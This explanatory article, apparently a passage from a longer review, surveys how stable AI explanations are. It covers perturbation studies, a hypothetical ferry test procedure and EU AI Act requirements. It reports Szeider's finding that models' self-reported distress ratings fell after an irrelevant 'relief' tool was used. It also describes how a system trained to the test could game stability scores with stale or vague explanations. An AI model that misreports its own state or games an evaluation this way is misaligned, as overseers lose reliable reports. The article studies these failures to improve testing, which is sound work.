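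The researchers altered the histories of 20 invented customers in five ways, such as adding random purchases, shuffling the order or removing details. Each change had five levels of severity, which gave 500 pairs of explanations for each of four models. The similarity score combined shared words, keywords and phrases with length. A score of 1 would mean the two explanations matched on all of these.

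The four models scored between 0.492 and 0.532, which the paper calls moderate robustness. The score barely depended on how much a customer's purchase history had changed, averaging 0.533 for the mildest changes and 0.524 for the most severe. In one of the five tests, the most severe changes replaced up to half of the purchases. The researchers take the small difference in scores as a sign that the models rely on a customer's general preferences more than on individual purchases.

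If so, explanations should be very similar after a mild change, yet the score was already close to 0.5. Variation between repeated runs is at least as plausible a cause. A model might describe the same history in different words each time, which would lower the score even if the history was unaltered. The paper gives no score for two explanations of an unaltered history, so we can't tell whether this happened. If that score were also about 0.53, the changes would have had almost no effect.

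Severe changes to the input should change the explanation. In one example, a customer who had bought beauty products got a skincare recommendation. After the researchers added sports purchases to the history, the explanation also mentioned an "active lifestyle". The score counts this as instability. The change is a fault if someone else using the account made the purchases, but it is sensible if the customer had taken up running.

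### Reports of strain in an impossible task

Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* tests what models report about their own state rather than the reasons they give for a decision. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With each action, they had to describe their state in a few words and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider uses these terms only for the models' outputs and doesn't assume that the models feel anything.

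In half of the 80 main runs, the models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "processing state" and relieved strain. In the other half, they had a neutral tool that reported all services were running normally. Neither tool affected the task, which remained impossible. The table shows the average rating when a model used the relief tool, and how much the ratings had changed by the next action.

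| Model | Rating when using the relief tool | Change after the relief tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.00 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 4.52 | −1.38 | −0.57 |
| **All four** | | **−1.17** | |

Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.1, because the difference between its two tools was not statistically significant. Its ratings were already close to the minimum, so they had little room to fall. The models' short descriptions are closer to explanations than the ratings are, but they changed less clearly. The share of positive descriptions, such as "calm", rose only from 34.5% to 39.4%, which could be chance.

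The models chose when to use the tools, so a model might have used the relief tool when its rating was unusually high, and the rating might then have fallen anyway. Comparing with the neutral tool only partly rules this out, since models may have used it at different moments. But ratings also rose less over the whole session in the runs with the relief tool, and that comparison doesn't depend on when a model used the tool. Grok's average rose by 1.26 points from the early actions to the late ones, compared with 2.78 in the runs with the neutral tool. For Gemini the difference was small (0.62 against 0.75).

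#### Was the description irrelevant?

The relief tool was irrelevant to the task but arguably relevant to the question, because Szeider asked the models to rate their processing state right after telling them that something had reset it. A model with no other way to check could reasonably take that message as evidence. Changing the spacing in a postcode adds no information about an applicant's income, whereas the relief tool is more like a false note on the loan application saying that the applicant's income has gone up. If the lender's system relies on the note, it has been misled, but it has a reason to change its explanation.

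Szeider's follow-up experiments address part of this objection. In one, Szeider told the models that any language about strain or resets was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still gave significantly lower ratings after using the tool. The instructions had removed any good reason to rely on the description, so this is better evidence of a fault than the main result. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

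Another experiment separated the tool's description from the message it returned. With the soothing description and a plainer message, ratings fell by 1.29 points, about as much as in the full test, so the description was enough to produce the effect.

#### Is a state like a reason?

A tester can check a stated reason, such as low income, by changing the income on the form. This experiment had no similar check on "I feel strained", because nobody measured the models' internal states. Szeider therefore leaves open whether the reports were unfaithful, or whether the description changed something inside the models and the reports were accurate, as a patient may really feel less pain after taking a placebo.

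On either reading, a falling rating doesn't measure progress, since no run ever succeeded. An engineer therefore shouldn't treat an AI agent's report that it is doing better as a sign that the job is going well. But the experiment doesn't show that these models would give unstable reasons for a loan decision. A model generates both ratings and reasons as text, and in either case it may write whatever fits the context. A separate test is needed to find out whether this affects reasons as much as ratings.

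Some of a model's reports about its own state are easier to check than others. "I'm uncertain" implies that the model's answers are more likely to be wrong, so a tester can compare such reports with the model's error rate.

### Are larger models steadier?

*RobustExplain* reports that the largest model's explanations were about 8% more stable than the smallest's, scoring 0.532 compared with 0.492. The score has no baseline, and again the models weren't explaining their own choices.

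The same team found a larger effect in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but the models did not write those explanations themselves. The researchers removed one word of a text at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its label fell, and treated the word with the biggest effect as the explanation. They then introduced typing errors, deletions, rewordings and other changes, and checked whether a different word had the biggest effect.

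The top word changed in about 15% of cases for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in 8% for one with 70 billion. For BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older models, it changed in 47%. The pattern was much the same among cases where the label stayed the same. This suggests that larger models rely more consistently on the same words, though it doesn't show that they would name those words if asked for their reasons.

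Studies of self-explanations have looked at model size mainly in relation to faithfulness. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how an input would have to change for them to give a different answer, then made the change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in how often the answer changed. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from larger Qwen 3 models were better for predicting the model's behaviour, but saw no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability.

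| Study | Own decisions? | Property | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, shopping recommendations | No | Similarity of explanations | Slightly higher |
| Zhang and colleagues, text classification | No, computed from outside | Stability of the most influential word | Clearly higher |
| Teofili and colleagues | Yes | Agreement between prompts | No consistent pattern |
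| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Yes | Faithfulness | Higher |
| Mayne and colleagues | Yes | Faithfulness | Higher in some model families, no clear trend among proprietary models |

None of these studies shows that larger models give more stable reasons for their own decisions. The only one that measured this directly compared three models from different companies. Claude-4.6-Sonnet's rankings agreed less across prompts than those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. ChatGPT-5's rankings agreed more than either on average. The companies train their models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

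Few tests cover newer models. Pawar and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they measured variation across repeated runs and whether the cited factors mattered, not whether the reasons stayed the same after a trivial change to the input. The file-format study did check whether models cited new evidence for an unchanged decision, but it used considerably older models.

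## What would a sound test of a self-explaining system look like?

A sound test would measure how often an explanation changes after harmless changes to the input, after changes that should alter the explanation, and after no change at all. Each of the studies described so far supplies part of such a test, and the procedure below combines these parts. It is not an existing standard and has not been tried as a whole.

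1. Define the explanation as the user receives it.
2. List changes to the input that should not matter, and changes that should.
3. Have people check both lists.
4. Run each input several times unchanged.
5. After harmless changes, keep the cases in which the output stayed the same.
6. Score how often the explanation changed.
7. Put a constant explanation and a random one through the same test as controls.

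An autonomous ferry makes a good example. Beyer and colleagues carried out their review as part of CAPTN X-FERRY, a German project on one. In this invented case, a passenger ferry detects a kayak ahead, slows from 8 knots to 4 and announces "Slowing down for a kayak ahead". All figures for this ferry are also invented.

### Where the announcement comes from

Suppose the ferry uses MAB-EX, short for monitor, analyse, build and explain. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed MAB-EX as a general design that engineers can add to almost any computing system. Each of its four stages can introduce instability.

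In the monitor stage, the software records sensor readings and the controller's commands. A little glare on the water might make the camera lose the kayak for a second, leaving a gap in the record. The software may also store its earlier explanations and its exchanges with users. If the ferry has just announced a kayak, rerunning the same scene gives the software a different input, because its history now includes that announcement. Testers therefore need to reset the memory before every run.

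The analyse stage determines whether anything needs explaining, either because somebody asks or because the software detects unusual behaviour. If the ferry announces only speed reductions of at least 4 knots, slowing to 4.1 knots instead of 4.0 would prevent the announcement.

In the build stage, the software looks for the cause in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. Blumreiter and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has to stop at roadworks although the road ahead looks clear. A tree lists the possible reasons, each with a condition that the software can check. Two reasons apply at once, because another car is coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. A system that reported only one reason could switch between the two, even though both are true. The ferry's tree might also have a sharp threshold, such as counting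 a kayak as a cause only within 60 metres. Measuring the distance as 61 metres instead of 59 could then change the explanation from the kayak to the crosswind.

A tree like this can also be very stable but wrong. People usually write it by hand, and it is independent of the code that steers the vehicle, so the two may disagree. Blumreiter and colleagues describe an alternative in which engineers attach reasons to executable rules. The same rules can serve as the control software, which ties the explanation more closely to the behaviour.

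Finally, the explain stage turns the result into a message that suits the recipient. A poorly designed template could omit the kayak and leave only "Slowing down for safety".

MAB-EX also includes a learning component that updates the explanation model and the software's model of its users. For example, the ferry might be unable to explain an emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather the first time but able to explain one the next time. That change would be an improvement, so testers should freeze the learning component during a test and repeat the test after each update.

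If the engineers log the result of every stage, they can find the first stage where two runs diverge. If the sensor records match but the tree returns a different cause, the fault is in the tree or its thresholds. If the records differ, rewriting the tree may not help.

### Choosing the changes

The ferry's explanation consists of its announcements and anything it displays to passengers, including any marker on the cabin map. The engineers assign each announcement to one of six causes: small craft, larger vessel, wind, shallow water, speed limit or sensor fault. They need to settle this list before the test because the categories determine which changes are counted. If "hazard" were a single category, a switch from blaming the kayak to blaming shallow water would not count as a change.

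Harmless changes could include a different colour for the kayaker's jacket, a gull far behind the ferry, or a position reading that is off by a few centimetres. The most useful relevant changes keep the slowdown but replace its cause. For instance, the engineers could remove the kayak and start a speed-limit zone at the same spot. The ferry should then slow as before, but its explanation should name the speed limit instead of the kayak.

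At least two people with different expertise should rate every change independently. A ferry captain might call the jacket's colour irrelevant, while a sensor engineer knows that the camera has trouble picking out a dark jacket against dark water. The raters should not see the ferry's explanation while rating, since they might then overlook whatever it leaves out. Raters agreed much less about altered reasoning in the middle of Le and colleagues' perturbation-strength scale than at its ends. The ferry test should therefore use only changes that all raters consider clearly harmless or clearly relevant.

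Raters can judge only what should make the ferry slow down. To find out what actually did, the engineers can remove the kayak from each altered scene in a simulator. If the ferry still slows down, something else was enough to slow it, and a new explanation may be correct.

### Fifteen per cent against ten

The engineers simulate 40 approaches with a kayak and run each one once as a reference. They then compare each reference run with unchanged repeats and with harmless variations. They have decided in advance to count the output as the same if the ferry starts slowing within one second of when it did in the reference run and its final speed is within 0.2 knots of the final speed in that run. They continue until they have 200 comparisons of each kind in which the ferry slowed as before and made an announcement.

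| | Cited cause changed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variations | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| Unchanged repeats | 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |

Without the repeats, the engineers might have blamed the harmless changes for all 30 switches, but about 20 would probably have occurred anyway. The remaining difference is five percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to +11.5. The harmless changes may therefore have had no effect, or may have doubled the rate of switches. The engineers would need nearly 700 comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

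Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they assume that all the comparisons are independent. But each approach supplies about five comparisons of each kind, which share a reference run. If results from the same approach have a correlation of 0.2, 200 comparisons contain only as much information as 111 independent ones. Simulating more approaches would therefore help more than repeating the same 40.

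The ferry has a problem even though the difference is uncertain. Passengers would hear a different reason 15% of the time after a harmless change, whatever the source of the variation, and the reason shouldn't change 10% of the time when nothing else has. The engineers should probably start with that 10% rate, for example by checking whether sensor messages arrive in a different order on each run. The comparison can't show which 10 of the 30 switches were due to the harmless changes, or whether the kayak was the true cause of the ferry's action.

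They should also report the cases they left out. Suppose the ferry did not slow as it had before in another 22 variations and 3 repeats. These cases matter because an unstable decision is a more urgent safety problem than an unstable announcement, and leaving them out may make the explanations look more stable than they are.

### Why the same rate can be good or bad

The engineers also run 200 relevant changes, such as replacing the kayak with a speed-limit zone. The cited cause changes in 150 of them, so responsiveness is 75%. The next table compares the ferry with three artificial explainers that ignore the scene.

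| Explainer | Changes after harmless variations | Changes after no variation | Changes after relevant variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Always cites a small craft | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks one of the six causes at random | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Cites a small craft 90% of the time and wind 10%, at random | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The explainer in the last row is nearly as stable as the ferry after harmless variations. The difference between them shows only after relevant changes, so a test has to report both responsiveness and stability. If the ferry's responsiveness had been 20% instead of 75%, its 15% after harmless variations would have been little better than chance.

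A changed explanation can still cite the wrong cause. Suppose the ferry cited the correct new cause in 130 of the 150 cases in which it changed its explanation. The engineers should then report both that 75% of relevant changes altered the explanation and that 65% led the ferry to cite the correct cause.

The artificial explainers also test the scoring software. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that two standard scores rated random noise almost as highly as an exact explanation, so a team can't assume its own code will catch noise. The expected rates for these controls are easy to calculate, and a large departure from them means the code has a bug. The random control has to draw a new cause for every run, because reusing an earlier draw would make even noise look stable.

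### Silence and second audiences

A ferry at level 2 or above on Beyer and colleagues' scale decides for itself when to explain, so it can also fail by giving no explanation. In another 14 variations and 4 repeats in the invented test, the ferry slowed as before but made no announcement.

If the engineers count silence as a change, the explanation changed or disappeared in 44 of 214 variations (21%) and 24 of 204 repeats (12%). The difference is now about 9 points, with an interval from about 2 to 16. That would be reasonable evidence that harmless changes do affect the explanations, which the cited causes alone didn't provide. The engineers must choose their main measure before seeing the results, or they could pick whichever supports the conclusion they want.

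Beyer and colleagues warn that constant explanations may cause users to overlook the important ones, so the test also needs scenes in which the ferry should stay quiet, such as a routine slowdown at the dock. Otherwise, a ferry that announced every movement would get a perfect score.

A sound test also checks whether messages for different people give the same cause. To keep the cause consistent, MAB-EX separates building an explanation from presenting it, according to *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022). Testers can therefore keep the built explanation fixed, change only the recipient, and ask people to identify the cause from each message.

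"Slowing down for a kayak ahead" and "Speed reduced: small craft at 55 metres, camera and radar agree" pass, because they differ only in detail. If the engineer's message were "Speed reduced: radar fault", the two would conflict. Testing each message separately isn't enough, because both could be stable from run to run and still contradict each other every time.

### Cost, rare failures and training to the test

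The test takes 683 runs, including the 40 reference runs and the cases left out. At two minutes each, that is about 23 hours of simulator time. Checking the 436 altered scenes at one minute each would take each rater a little over seven hours, though raters could save time by approving types of change and spot-checking examples. Tests on the water would cost far more than simulation. Replaying recorded sensor data is cheaper than testing on the water, but the kayaker in a recording can't react if the ferry slows down earlier than it did originally.

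An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 20 of the 200 harmless variations added slight glare, and that the cited cause changed in 12 of them. That would leave 18 changes among the other 180, or 10%, the same rate as for unchanged repeats, so glare would account for the entire difference between the variations and the repeats. But if the engineers only noticed this pattern afterwards, they would have to confirm it with new scenes, because some group of variations will often look bad by chance.

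They could also search for the worst variation, but repeat variation makes false alarms likely. If the stated cause changes in 10% of runs anyway, trying 20 variations will produce at least one change 88% of the time, even if none of them has any effect. The engineers should therefore rerun the suspicious variation and the original scene many times each and compare the rates. They should report any confirmed case separately, because it doesn't show how often passengers will encounter the failure.

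The test becomes less informative once developers train a system to pass it. The easiest way to score well on harmless changes is to repeat the last announcement whenever the new scene looks similar. A ferry that did this would continue to announce the kayak as its reason after the kayak had left. Vague announcements such as "Slowing down for safety" would also help, because they are never exactly wrong.

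To guard against this, testers can make harmless and relevant changes the same size. Moving the kayak five metres along the ferry's path should not change the explanation, but moving it five metres out of the path may remove the reason to slow down. A system that ignores all small changes would fail the second test. Testers should also withhold some scenes and types of change from the developers.

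### Do laws or standards require stable explanations?

The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its right to an explanation doesn't mention stability. *Article 86*, whose official text is on the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan applicant could qualify, unless other EU law already provides the same right.

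Some researchers find a stricter requirement in the Act. Zhang and colleagues write in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* that high-risk systems must give explanations that are "consistent and auditable", but Article 86 contains neither word. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) argue more fully in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. A legal expert among them translated the Act's provisions into technical properties, and they concluded that stability is mandatory under Article 86 and under the rules on transparency, human oversight and technical documentation.

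That conclusion is plausible, since people can hardly contest a decision if the reason given for it keeps changing. But it is an interpretation of the Act's purpose, and it sets no limit against which a ferry or a lender could be tested. Sovrano and colleagues also rated explanation methods for stability from 1 to 5, giving SHAP a 4 and LIME a 1. They based these ratings on the literature and their own judgement rather than new measurements, and warn that the scores don't prove legal compliance.

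European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance with the Act. These may set more precise requirements, possibly including a stability test. Günther and colleagues report that the Act's main rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.

A team that adopts the procedure above should also check it against ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on objectives and approaches for explainability.

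Aviation guidance addresses a related problem, though it doesn't bind ferry operators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA notes that a restricted vocabulary with fixed syntax gives users a "constant and homogeneous outcome" but reduces flexibility. The wording is then predictable, but a ferry with fixed sentences could still switch its explanation from the kayak to the wind. EASA (2026) has since consulted on a new edition that also covers operations with no human user present.

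Stability is also missing from a recent proposal intended as a step toward standards for self-explaining systems. *In Terms of Explainability* lists nine requirements, including correctness, timing and understandability, but mentions consistency only as one aspect of how a system presents information. The correctness requirement would help, because explanations would have to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. However, a correct model can still produce a different explanation if glare changes its sensor data.

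Günther and colleagues suggest "explanation cards" as a way to pass test results on to the people who need them. Each card accompanies an explanation and describes when it holds. One example, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice remains valid with higher savings, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but that a new job or more dependants could change the decision. Access to the tree let the researchers state these limits exactly. The ferry's engineers have only a sample of runs, so their card for the crew would have to be more cautious. They might write that, in simulated tests, the stated cause was often unreliable in glare.
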